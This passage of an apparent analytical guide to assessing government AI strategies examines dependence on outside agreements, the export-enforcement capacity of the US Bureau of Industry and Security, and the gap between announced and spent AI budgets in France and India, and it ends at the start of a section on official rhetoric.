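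Much of the remaining work depends on other people. Under NNSA's request for proposals, the leaseholder has to design, finance, permit, build and operate the project. World Nuclear News reported in *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River* that developers must also secure agreements with utilities to connect new generation to the grid. The table gives a rough count of the agreements still needed for the first, gas-powered stage. NNSA named the lease, permits and reviews, but some of the other participants are guesses based on what such a project usually needs.

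| Remaining step | Who has to agree | Who might unblock it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | NNSA; Amentum | The energy secretary can improve the government's offer, but can't make Amentum accept it |
| Permits | Federal environmental officials; probably state air and water regulators | The White House can press the federal officials; the governor may be able to press the state ones |
| Safety and security reviews | Federal safety reviewers; federal security reviewers | The energy secretary can add staff or settle disputes |
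| Power | A gas supplier; a utility | Amentum can pay more for gas; energy regulators may be able to speed up a grid connection |
| Finance | Lenders or investors; a company that will use the computing power | Amentum can offer better terms, and the government could share some of the risk |

That makes ten agreements, six of them from people outside the federal government. If each has a 0.90 chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.35. But they probably aren't independent, because the four federal agreements depend on how much the administration wants the project, and the five commercial ones depend on how much companies expect to earn from AI. If the agreements in each group all succeeded or all failed together, and the state regulators decided separately, the chance would be about 0.73.

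Bowen's points apply here too. Amentum presumably wants more government contracts, so it has a reason not to withdraw over a small disagreement. Leasing the land in phases may allow building to start before everyone has agreed to everything. But the commercial participants may wait for each other, with lenders wanting a customer first and the customer wanting a power supply first. NNSA's announcement named no company that would use the data centre.

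Water could become another obstacle. Van Brimmer counted 12 data centre projects in the Savannah River basin, whose combined power demand is almost as large as New York City's. Many of the power plants that would serve them draw water from the river, and environmental groups worry about how much the river can supply. These groups don't have to approve anything at Savannah River, but they may be able to persuade someone who does, or challenge a permit in court. If regulators limit the total water that power plants can take, approving one project could make it harder to approve the next.

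### Documents and buildings

By contrast, the Treasury's guidance on the tax treatment of AI training requires the Treasury to write it and its lawyers to clear it, and the White House may want to see it first. Everyone involved works for the same president, and nobody has to find a lender or a gas turbine. If four agreements each have a 0.95 chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all four is about 0.81, even if they are independent.

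The Wilson Center audited all 103 recommendations and found the same pattern. The record was strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where success depended on construction, new money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. The Commerce Department, for instance, set up its programme for exporting American AI technology and received 78 applications, but by late August 2026 it had not publicly named any package for priority support. Even after it does, the package will need financing and a willing foreign customer.

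It would be unfair to mark a government down simply because its plan depends on long chains of agreements. Power stations require such chains, and the AI industry needs power stations more than it needs guidance about them. Some agreements are also worth requiring. A security review at a site that handles nuclear materials is there for a good reason, and the EDA's argument with World Airways over hiring was about the whole purpose of the programme.

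For each commitment, an assessor should count the agreements that are outside the government's control and ask who can unblock each one. The answer should be a person with some power over whoever is refusing, such as the authority to overrule them or the money to change their mind, and not just "the administration". If nobody has that power, the government needs another route to the same result. The Department of Energy has a partial alternative because it chose four sites for data centres. If each site had a 0.35 chance of getting one and the outcomes were independent, the chance of getting at least one data centre would be about 0.82. But a slump in AI investment would hurt all four sites at once, and the energy secretary couldn't do much about that.

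## Whether agencies can do what the plan assigns them

In *Rule #1*, published in Government Executive, the Harvard lecturer Robert Behn suggests that policy designers should ask whether an organisation can do a job before they assign it, and what else the organisation would need. He thinks many of them never ask, since they rarely have to carry out the policy themselves.

Whether an agency can carry out a task is easier to judge in parts. The agency needs enough staff, expertise, legal powers, information and working systems for the task, and whichever is scarcest limits what it can achieve. For example, doubling the number of inspectors won't let an agency inspect a data centre if they have no legal right to enter it.

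The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has had trouble with all five. It licenses exports of sensitive technology and investigates illegal exports. America's AI Action Plan depends on it for the new controls on chip-making equipment and also recommends more checks abroad on where advanced AI chips have ended up.

### Five kinds of shortage

Staff are the easiest part of an agency's capacity to count. Kessler (2026), head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau's enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas, and he asked for 669 and 65. He said his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. A year earlier the bureau had only 12 officers overseas, in ten cities, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025). Some of the 25 may be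 vacant posts, so an assessor should ask how many people are working abroad.

An agency can have plenty of staff but too few experts. Before an investigator can charge anyone with smuggling a circuit board, an engineer has to determine whether the board needed a licence. In 2025 the bureau had 33 technical staff doing this for about 150 criminal investigators. Doubling the number of investigators without hiring more engineers would have created a backlog of cases awaiting technical review. The bureau anticipated this and requested 19 more technical staff along with the new investigators.

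The bureau has also been losing experienced people. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report from April 2026, put turnover among rulemaking and licensing staff at nearly 20% in a year. Those who left included the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Much of the report rests on anonymous sources, and a person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed parts of it, but the figures for the fall in total headcount (101 people, or 19%, since 2024) come from the government's personnel office. Most of the extra money Congress gave the bureau for 2026 is for enforcement and won't replace the licensing staff.

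Legal powers limit what even a well-staffed agency can do. The largest civil fine for breaking the export rules is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), the bureau's head of enforcement, testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that this is too little to deter anyone. Suppose a company expects a 20% profit on a large illegal sale and worries only about the fine. A 10% chance of being fined twice the sale's value would cancel that profit on average, so the sale is worth making if the chance of getting caught is lower. Prison sentences and forfeiture change that calculation, but they require a criminal case. In February 2026 the bureau fined Applied Materials, a supplier of chip-making equipment, $252 million. That was the legal maximum, so more investigators couldn't have obtained a larger fine for the same violations.

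Time limits also affect what an agency can enforce, because one with too few staff to clear its backlog permanently loses the cases it doesn't reach in time. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that Peters asked Congress to let the bureau pursue violations for ten years instead of five.

Officials can also have the skill and authority to make a decision but lack the facts. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State help review export licences. *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that BIS does not give them ready access to all the relevant information, which is spread across several classified and unclassified systems. A reviewer in one of these departments could therefore approve a shipment they would have questioned if they had seen a file at BIS.

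Agencies' day-to-day systems get the least attention, probably because they are dull. After some shipments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends an officer to check that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. A 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, on BIS's efforts to combat China's military use of civilian technology, covered 642 such checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years. Of these, 99 were still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put a buyer on the bureau's watch list after an unsatisfactory check.

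A supervisor partly blamed the case-management software, which can't send reminders. Someone had to open each record to see whether it was overdue, and managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. A weekly list of overdue checks might have fixed this, but extra officers in Beijing would not have.

The same audit shows that BIS checked 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. This rate doesn't measure the coverage of AI chips, because the total includes every kind of export, most of which do not need inspection. To judge that coverage, an assessor would need the number of chip shipments and the number of checks on them.

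### Working back from the last official

One way to find what is scarce before a plan fails is to start planning from the bottom. *Backward mapping* (Elmore, 1979) contrasts this with the usual method, in which planners begin with the minister's aim and work out what each level below should do. Richard Elmore, an American education policy researcher, thought the usual method assumes that the people at the top control what happens further down. He proposed starting with the behaviour the policy is meant to change and the official closest to it. The planner then works upward, asking at each level how far the people there can affect that behaviour and what they need to do so, and writes the minister's instructions last.

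For smuggled AI chips, the procedure might go like this:

1. The behaviour is a data-centre company in Southeast Asia reselling American chips to a buyer in China who could not get a licence.
2. The last official who can do something about it on the spot is the export control officer who visits the data centre. The officer needs to know which chips should be there, preferably by serial number, and needs the time to go, permission to enter and enough technical knowledge to recognise the chips.
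3. An analyst in Washington chooses which sites the officer visits. The analyst needs shipping records, licence files and intelligence, and a system that shows which visits are overdue.
4. If the chips are missing, an investigator takes over, and needs an engineer's opinion and a penalty worth pursuing.
5. The head of the bureau has to hire these people and fix their systems, which takes money from Congress.
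6. The commerce secretary may have to persuade the foreign government to let the officer in.

The planner writes the order last. If officers already make enough visits but can't tell whether the servers they see are the ones the exporter shipped, the most useful step would be to require exporters to report serial numbers rather than to do more checks.

Time seems to be short at the second step. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and export control officers did about 88% of them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The 12 officers averaged about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days, including travel. They also have to advise companies and deal with foreign governments. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, counted only 11 officers in 2025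 and dozens of countries with none assigned to them. The amendment would require at least 30 officers.

Backward mapping starts with the officer, who can explain what goes wrong on a visit but can't say much about shipments that nobody chose to check. Planners therefore need another source of information on those shipments, such as records of smuggling cases that began with a tip-off.

### A workload calculation

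Agencies often describe themselves as overstretched, and a rough calculation can show by how much. In its 2026 budget request, BIS said its field agents carried an average of 23 cases each, compared with a typical load of 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The table assumes that all 150 or so investigators carry the average load and each has 1,600 hours a year for cases after leave and training.

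| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to handle | 150 agents × 23 cases | 3,450 |
| Hours available | 150 agents × 1,600 hours | 240,000 |
| Hours per case now | 240,000 ÷ 3,450 | About 70 |
| Hours per case at the other agencies | 1,600 ÷ 10, and 1,600 ÷ 6 | 160 to 267 |
| Agents needed to match them | 3,450 ÷ 10, and 3,450 ÷ 6 | 345 to 575 |

The 1,600 hours are a guess, but an error there would not change the number of agents needed, because it would change the hours available and the hours per case by the same proportion. The number of cases matters more. Elsewhere in the same request, BIS gave the average as 26 cases plus 19 leads. Counting only the 26 cases would raise the need to between 390 and 650 agents.

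BIS asked for 193 more agents, which would have made about 343, with ten cases each. It told Congress that the load would fall to "approximately 6 to 10", but ten is the top of that range and assumes that the number of cases stays the same. The number would probably rise, since BIS also said its agents were too busy to pursue many potential violations. If each new agent opened five cases that the bureau would otherwise have missed, the average would be about 13. According to Torres, the 2027 request was for nearly 290 more agents. Added to the original 150, they would bring the load to about eight cases each, not counting new cases.

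The comparison is somewhat suspect because the bureau chose it while asking for money, and an FBI case may be bigger than a BIS one. The cases also cover far more than AI. The bureau's convictions in fiscal 2025 included people who had sent guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a machine tool to Russia. The calculation supports the claim that BIS was short of investigators, but can't show how many it needs for chip cases.

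### Agencies that only look capable

A government can also respond to a shortage by creating an organisation that looks capable but can't perform. Development economists call this isomorphic mimicry. It is a central idea in *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017), a book on why governments in poorer countries struggle to carry out their policies.

*Folk and the Formula* (Pritchett 2013), a lecture on the same problem, describes a test in which other researchers posted ten letters to made-up addresses in each of 157 countries. Every country had what looked like a postal service and had promised under an international agreement to return such letters within 30 days. Finland and Norway returned all ten, but 16 countries returned none.

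Official records can make an agency look more capable than it is. In an experiment in Rajasthan, India, some government nurses got better time clocks, outside checks on attendance and bonuses for turning up. After 18 months, only a third were at their clinics on the required days, the same as among nurses without the scheme. But the official records showed absences on about 5% of days.

An AI strategy that tells every department to appoint a chief AI officer could create posts that exist in name only. A department might give the title to its head of IT, who already has a full-time job, and provide no staff, budget or authority to stop a project. The government could then report that every department has a chief AI officer, even though that department buys and uses AI as it did before. To find out whether the post is real, an assessor could ask for an example of a project that the officer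 stopped or changed, and ask who objected.

An agency can sometimes create a post first and develop the capacity to do the work later. A chief AI officer with no staff has at least some standing to ask for them, and may be able to build a proper office within a few years. Pritchett is sceptical of this route. He argues that formal organisations usually consolidate practices that already work, so copying the organisation before those practices exist reverses the usual order. His examples come from developing countries, however, and a department that already has good lawyers and engineers may find it easier to make a new post effective.

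A new AI office may not survive its first big task. Andrews and colleagues use the term "premature load bearing" for giving an organisation more than it can yet handle, which can cause its existing capability to collapse. If a new chief AI officer has two assistants and must review 400 AI systems in 90 days, they will probably approve most of them unread. Other staff in the agency then learn that the review is a formality, and the office may find it harder to stop a dangerous system later than if it had started with the 20 riskiest.

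Rapid growth can itself strain an agency. If BIS more than doubled its enforcement posts in a year, its experienced agents would have to spend much of their time training new ones, so the agency might handle fewer cases at first. The funding could still be justified, but results would be unlikely to double in the first year.

The EU AI Act creates a similar risk in 27 countries. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while each member state has to designate authorities to police most other AI systems. A government can do that by naming an existing regulator without adding any posts, so the number of countries that have named an authority is a poor measure of enforcement. The lawmakers seem to have foreseen this problem, because the Act requires governments to give these authorities enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and to report to the Commission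 every two years on whether their resources are adequate. An assessor should ask for those reports and for the number of technical posts that are filled.

### Why past performance is better evidence than capacity

In *Beyond State Capacity* (2020), Martin Williams, a researcher in public management, accepts that "capacity" is useful for comparing states over centuries, but thinks it misleads people about particular agencies and policies. An agency is made up of many people with different knowledge and goals, but the term implies a single mind that does its best to carry out clear instructions. These people also answer to ministers, legislators, auditors, interest groups and others, who keep fighting over a policy after the formal decision.

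His best example is healthcare.gov, the website where Americans were supposed to buy health insurance from 2013. The federal government had skilled people, money to hire more and strong political reasons to succeed, yet the launch failed badly. Many of the right people were in the wrong places, contractors got inconsistent guidance, and employees seem to have hidden important information from each other. An assessor who checked only for staff, skills and powers would probably have predicted success.

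The checklist could mislead at BIS as well. According to Transport Topics, Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, although his predecessors had rarely looked at individual applications. The person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that this closer control had caused a backlog. If it did, hiring more licensing officers would mainly increase the number of applications waiting for Kessler's review.

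Williams recommends measuring what an agency has done, because capacity is a guess about what it might do. For BIS, that means looking at how its results changed:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on foreign buyers (fiscal years) | Over 1,440 | 1,840 |
| Indictments (calendar years) | 112 | 162 |
| Civil and criminal penalties (calendar years) | About $16 million | About $324 million |
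| Seizures (fiscal years) | Over 2,600 | 232 |

The rise in checks is impressive for an agency with about a dozen officers abroad. The penalty total is less informative because it depends heavily on when big cases finish. One settlement, with the software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. The fall in seizures is so steep that BIS may have changed how it counts them. None of these figures shows whether fewer chips reached buyers who shouldn't have them.

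CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, can also be judged by its published work. The Wilson Center found that by August 2026 CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3. This work is better evidence that CAISI can test models than its budget or staff numbers. But Chinese developers usually publish their models for anyone to download, so the evaluations are weaker evidence that CAISI could test an American model kept on its developer's own servers. To test such a model, CAISI would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

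The Wilson Center also found no public record of how other agencies use CAISI's evaluation results. The official who ultimately needs them might be in another department, deciding whether to buy a model. If that official has never seen a CAISI evaluation, or can't tell what it means for the purchase, a bigger testing budget won't help.

Past performance can't be used to judge a new agency, which has none. Williams also admits that researchers know little about how well a public agency's current results predict its future ones. It makes sense to look first at how an agency handled the most similar task it has had, then use the five parts to explain the result and identify how the new task differs. "Capacity" then always refers to a particular job, which answers much of his objection.

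### Unable or unwilling

An agency that doesn't enforce a rule may lack the means, or the people in charge may not want to enforce it. More money helps only in the first case. One way to tell the two cases apart is to look at a task the agency has recently shown it can do.

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations that Americans generally need a licence to supply. It added 142 names in 2025, while it was losing staff. When Kessler testified in July 2026, it had added none for eight months, during a trade truce with China, according to Legis1 (2026), a news service that covers Congress. Some of the staff who prepare the additions may have left, but that would more plausibly have slowed the work than stopped it. Members of both parties at the hearing suspected that trade talks had taken priority, and the evidence favours that explanation.

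The unfinished checks in China look more like inability than unwillingness. Nobody has suggested that managers wanted them left unfinished, and when the auditors pointed them out, BIS flagged the buyers for extra scrutiny. Its repeated requests for more agents and the larger fines also count against the idea that it doesn't want to enforce anything. But an agency can lack investigators for smuggling cases and also be unwilling to add a Chinese company to a list.

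Slow licensing is harder to classify. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, against more than 45,000 the year before by Kamlager-Dove's count. The bureau reported an average time of 62 days, hardly longer than in 2024, but that average covers only the applications it processed. Transport Topics listed several possible causes. The loss of staff and a 43-day government shutdown made the bureau less able to process licences. An instruction to suspend processing early in 2025 was a choice, and so were the reviews by top officials. Companies also submitted 15% fewer applications, which reflects neither the bureau's capacity nor those choices. Monthly figures would help to separate these causes, since a pause should show up as a sudden drop and a loss of staff as a gradual one.

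Sometimes the government has changed the rule. At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that Nvidia had begun shipping its H200 AI chips to China under licence. The administration had decided to allow these sales, so they were not a failure by BIS to enforce a ban, though someone who wants tighter controls may consider the decision a mistake.

How an agency responds to easy requests also helps show whether it can do what a plan assigns it. In 2025 GAO found that BIS had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016, although its funding had roughly doubled since 2013. GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan and three improvements to how BIS shares information and consults other departments about licences. Commerce agreed with all four recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not intend to respond further, and GAO still lists them as open. The department may be doing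 some of the work without reporting it. But a workforce plan should take a few people a few months, and without one Congress has little basis for deciding whether 370 more enforcement posts are too many or too few.

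## From announced sums to money spent

An agency can't hire people or rent computers with money it hasn't received, and governments often announce far more than their agencies end up getting. Public money can go through six stages:

- Announced: the government names a sum in public, often for several years at once and sometimes with private money mixed in.
- Budgeted: the legislature or finance ministry makes an amount available for a set period.
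- Revised: the finance ministry raises or cuts that amount partway through the period.
- Committed: the government signs a contract or grant agreement that promises money to a particular recipient.
- Paid: the money leaves the government's account.
- Used: the final recipient spends it on its purpose, such as a researcher's salary or an hour of computing.

The same programme can look generously funded at one stage and underfunded at another. The usual summary measure is the utilisation rate, the money spent divided by the money made available for the same period. But "made available" can mean the original budget, the revised budget or the commitments, so the rate is only useful if its author says which one they used.

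### What France's 35% measures

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, examines the second phase of the country's AI strategy, which covers 2023 to 2025. In November 2021 the government announced €2.1 billion for this phase, including €1.5 billion from the state. The state eventually set aside €1.055 billion within France 2030, a large public investment plan. The auditors describe this as a third less than the state's announced share, though it is closer to 30% less. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed €830 million and paid €289 million.

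The auditors' summary mentions the €1.1 billion and then reports that only 35% had been consumed. A reader could easily conclude that the state had spent about €370 million. The second chapter shows that the 35% is payments divided by commitments. Other divisors give lower rates for the same €289 million:

| Divisor | Amount | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | €830 million | 35% |
| Programmed | €1,055 million | 27% |
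| Announced (state's share) | €1,500 million | 19% |

A minister who wanted a better figure could also point out that the state had committed 79% of the programmed money. All four percentages are correct, but 27% is the best guide to how much of its own budget the government had used. Dividing by commitments leaves out any programme that never reached a contract, so a government could raise its rate by signing fewer contracts. In France, this left out €40 million for research chairs, €27 million for the use of generative AI, and €36 million for evaluating the safety of AI models, including the work of a new national institute. Together these made up about a tenth of the programmed budget.

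The rates also varied a lot between areas. In the table, the figures for adoption by companies are the totals minus the other rows.

| Area | Programmed (€ million) | Committed | Paid | Paid ÷ programmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 525 | 136 | 20% |
| AI in devices, energy-saving AI and trustworthy AI | 221 | 185 | 95 | 43% |
| Generative AI and computing | 136 | 109 | 50 | 37% |
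| Adoption by companies | 10 | About 10 | About 7 | About 70% |

Company adoption had the smallest budget and the highest utilisation rate. It received only 1% of the money, although the main aim of this phase was to spread AI through the economy. The government spent most of that money, but a high utilisation rate can't show that the budget was big enough.

Two programmes account for almost a third of all payments. The state had paid the full €50 million for a European microelectronics project and nearly all of the €40 million for extending Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Without them, the share of programmed money that had been paid falls from 27% to 21%. A computer usually requires a large payment soon after the contract is signed, whereas a research grant pays salaries over several years.

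That difference matters for the largest programme, which funds nine university centres for AI research and teaching, known as IA Clusters. The state had committed all €360 million and paid €61 million, or 17%. Payments were slightly ahead of an even pace, since the state made the first commitments in November 2024 and only seven months, or about 12%, of the five-year funding period had passed. The delay came earlier, when the government took three years to go from announcing the programme to committing any money. It already had the universities' bids for the last two of those years.

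The Cour des comptes blames this mostly on the way France 2030 is run. Any decision above €15 million needed approval from a committee of senior officials and then from the prime minister, which took several months. Officials also waited for politicians to confirm programmes at annual events such as the technology fair VivaTech. These are clearance points like those Pressman and Wildavsky counted in Oakland. Meanwhile the government cut the clusters' budget from €450 million to €360 million and their duration from seven years to five, which disrupted the selection.

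Some of the delay had better reasons. Officials sent proposals back several times for improvement, and the state gave existing institutes bridging money to continue their work. The government also had to find money for generative AI, which it had not treated as a priority in 2021.

New announcements make the totals harder to follow. *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Valentin, 2026), a written question from a member of the National Assembly, cites another €655 million that the government announced in June 2026. The government had also moved the research chairs into the strategy's third phase, so anyone who adds up the sums for both phases may count that €40 million twice. Officials estimate that France 2030 as a whole had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024, four times the €830 million, but this figure covers many programmes outside the AI strategy.

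### The IndiaAI Mission's shrinking budgets

Indian budgets are in crore, a unit of ten million. The cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission over five years, or about $1.3 billion according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The annual budgets have been much smaller. The table combines budget figures from Menon's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (2026) with the spending that a parliamentary committee reviewed, reported in ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026).

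| Financial year (April to March) | Budget (₹ crore) | Revised budget | Spent | Spent ÷ budget | Spent ÷ revised budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 | 3.5% | 11% |
| 2025–26, to December | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 | 13% | 32% |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – | – | – |

The government cut its budget partway through the year, which made its utilisation rate two or three times higher without any extra spending. An assessor should therefore report the rate against both the original and the revised budget. The revised rate shows whether officials could spend what they still expected to spend mid-year, and the original rate shows how far they had fallen behind their plan.

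Part-year spending also needs to be compared with how much of the year has passed. By the end of December 2025, three quarters of the way through the financial year, the Mission had spent about a third of its revised budget. To use the rest, it would have had to spend ₹543 crore in three months, more than twice what it had spent in nine. Menon plots ₹800 crore as the actual expenditure for that year but explains in a note that this is the revised estimate. Anyone who copied the chart without the note would report a utilisation rate of 40%, counting money that the Mission had mostly not spent.

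Spending seems to have sped up. The personal website veda.ng, citing a government reply to parliament, reports that IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026. The Mission's spending up to December was ₹276 crore. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since the IndiaAI office can receive money before it pays anyone. Even the larger figure is only 3.9% of the five-year total.

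The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology spent little in the first year because it was still setting up the programme. According to its *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to parliament, the ministry invited companies to offer computing services in August 2024 and stopped taking bids on 28 November, almost eight months into the financial year. Officials told the committee that they had also needed time to set up the organisation, consult people and write guidelines. They could have foreseen most of this, so ₹552 crore was an unrealistic first-year budget.

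The ministry asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026–27 and got half. Das (2026), in *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending*, attributes the cut to the Mission's slow spending. If the Mission had spent all of its revised 2025–26 budget and then all of its 2026–27 budget, it would have used ₹1,819 crore in three years, or 18% of the approved ₹10,372 crore, and would have to spend the other ₹8,553 crore in two. The approved total is better understood as a limit on spending than as a forecast of it.

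### More than 38,000 "onboarded" processors

Despite this low spending, the Mission appears to have far exceeded its best-known target, which was to provide at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips used to train and run AI models. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) reported that the Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs by March 2026.

The government asked cloud companies to bid for the right to rent out GPU time through a public portal, and approved those that accepted its prices. It didn't buy these chips itself, so the number onboarded is roughly the number of GPUs the companies have agreed to make available. In a reply recorded by the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, the ministry compared its target of 10,000 with what the bidders had offered.

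Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies can apply to use the GPUs. The user pays about 60% of the price and the government about 40%, according to press reports that veda.ng cites. An H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, rents for around ₹140 an hour, so the user would pay about ₹84 and the government about ₹56. The government pays nothing if nobody rents the chip.

The number of GPUs falls at each stage, much as the money does. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that in June 2025 companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 that the government had approved. According to veda.ng, the *Economic Times* later reported on a letter from IndiaAI to the companies, which gave these figures:

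| Stage | GPUs | Share of those committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by companies | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| In use | 7,418 | 22% |

On this count, fewer GPUs were in use than the 10,000 originally targeted. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also found that users were running only about a fifth of the GPUs on the portal. It attributed this to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Even with a 40% discount, the price may still be too high for some start-ups.

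Hours of computing would be a better measure than the number of chips, but the published figure is probably incomplete. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved about 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. All the onboarded GPUs together could supply that in ten days. Sarvam alone, a start-up that builds AI models for Indian languages, reportedly got 4,096 GPUs for six months, or about 18 million hours. The total therefore seems to leave out the largest users.

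Spending is low partly because the government got companies to compete on price and bear the cost of idle chips, and partly because users couldn't rent GPUs that hadn't been installed. But the Mission could report so many GPUs for so little money mainly because it was counting offers, which cost it almost nothing.

A rough calculation supports this. The average price after three rounds of bidding was about ₹115 an hour. If all 38,231 GPUs ran continuously at that price and the government paid 40%, the subsidy would cost about ₹1,540 crore a year, more than the whole Mission's budget for 2026–27. So the government has onboarded more computing than it has budgeted to subsidise. If only the 7,418 GPUs ran continuously, the subsidy would cost about ₹300 crore a year, much closer to what the Mission has been spending.

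People also confuse approved subsidies with paid ones. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, describes more than ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidy as "disbursed". That is far more than the Mission had spent in total, so most of it was probably approved but not yet paid. Some of it may not be a simple grant either. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support* reports that the government expects a small stake in Sarvam in return for its subsidy.

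By October 2026 officials were openly worried about demand. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," one said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government is likely to encourage the companies supplying the GPUs to sell computing abroad at commercial rates. Under new terms for the next 10,000 GPUs, it will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and give it out as people apply, instead of paying when someone uses a chip.

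The change could make the Mission's spending look much better without any increase in use. At the two example prices in the article, ₹57 and ₹168 an hour, five years of continuous time on 10,000 GPUs would cost about ₹2,500 crore to ₹7,400 crore. The whole five-year allocation for computing is about ₹4,568 crore. The government will presumably negotiate a discount, and may not buy every hour. Once it pays in advance, the utilisation rate will no longer give even indirect evidence of use, so an assessor will need to know how many hours people ran the chips and what they ran on them.

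### When underspending is prudent and fast spending is a warning

Governments sometimes underspend because they withhold money until conditions are met. India's main semiconductor programme spent ₹638 crore in 2024–25, 9% of its original budget and 17% of the revised one. The ministry explained that it pays its share of a factory's cost only alongside verified private investment, and that companies were still meeting the conditions for signing the agreements. If it had spent the whole budget on schedule, it would have paid for factories that companies hadn't built. Its mistake was to budget so much, because another programme might have used the money that year. The parliamentary committee asked for more realistic budgeting.

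Paying by results can protect public money even when a policy is doing badly. India also offers incentives for making computers there, which companies can claim only after reaching set levels of investment and sales. By February 2025, companies had invested about a fifth of the target amount and produced 3% of the target output, according to Menon. The government was right not to pay for computers that companies hadn't made, but the programme still wasn't working.

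Officials can also describe ordinary delay as caution. Business Standard's *Parl panel flags underspending in Atal Innovation Mission by NITI Aayog* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee was not convinced when the government blamed underspending in an innovation programme on the need for "fresh due diligence" on recipients. An assessor can test such an explanation by asking what condition the recipients had to meet, whether that condition was set before the money was late, and how many applicants failed the checks. Officials who were being careful should have records that answer these questions.

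Another defence of slow spending is that computing gets cheaper. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that chips lose most of their value within a few years, and that the government should put more of its money into data in Indian languages. This is a good argument against rushing to buy chips, but it is weaker against renting them by the hour, since the cloud company bears the loss as they age. It is stronger against the plan to buy five years of GPU time. However, a lower price in 2029 does little for a researcher who needs computing now.

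Fast spending is suspect when officials have a reason to get rid of money. If they expect the finance ministry to cut next year's budget because they underspent, they may sign whatever contracts are ready just before the fiscal year ends. Monthly payment figures would show this rush, but payments can also surge late in the year because a large contract happens to finish then.

The pace of spending varies widely even among established ministries. Business Standard's *Skill development, corporate affairs ministries top H1 FY27 underspenders* (2026) found that the Indian government had spent 48% of its annual budget halfway through the 2026–27 financial year. The railways ministry had spent 77% and the skills ministry 8%. The skills ministry probably has a problem, unless most of its bills come late in the year. The railways may be building quickly, or may run out of money before March. An assessor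 would have to check what the railways had built to find out which.

France's extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer passes that test. The state committed the money within six months of announcing the project and had paid 99% of it by June 2025. The enlarged machine was running by the time of the audit, and researchers were asking for more than five times the computing it could supply.

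## How official language shapes later enforcement

Staff, money and agreements limit what a government can do, but within those limits officials choose which rules to enforce and against whom. Their leaders' statements can change those choices even if the budget stays the same. An assessor who wants to predict how a government will treat AI companies therefore has to read its AI strategy's passages about a race for global dominance, even though someone listing only the strategy's commitments can skip them.

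### How words reach a case

Officials learn from speeches which cases their superiors will reward. US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district, are the clearest example. The president nominates them and can dismiss them, and many hope to become judges or run for office. They can't pursue every case, so if the president talks about drugs every week, they know to put their lawyers on drug cases without being ordered to.

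Officials can also copy a strategy's wording when they write orders and set up new units. A phrase from the strategy can appear a few months later in the assigned duties of a team of lawyers.

Companies also respond to official language. Suppose a company thinks an investigation of its product would cost it $10 million. If a regulator's speech raises the chance of an investigation from 1% to 5%, the expected cost rises from $100,000 to $500,000. The company may withdraw the product even though the regulator has only given a speech.

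Official statements can also become evidence in court, as when a company cites a minister's remarks to argue that a decision had an improper motive. *Beyond the Bully Pulpit: Presidential Speech in the Courts*, a Texas Law Review article, notes that presidents have used speech to govern for at least a century and considers how much weight judges should give it.

### Edelman's case for ignoring the words

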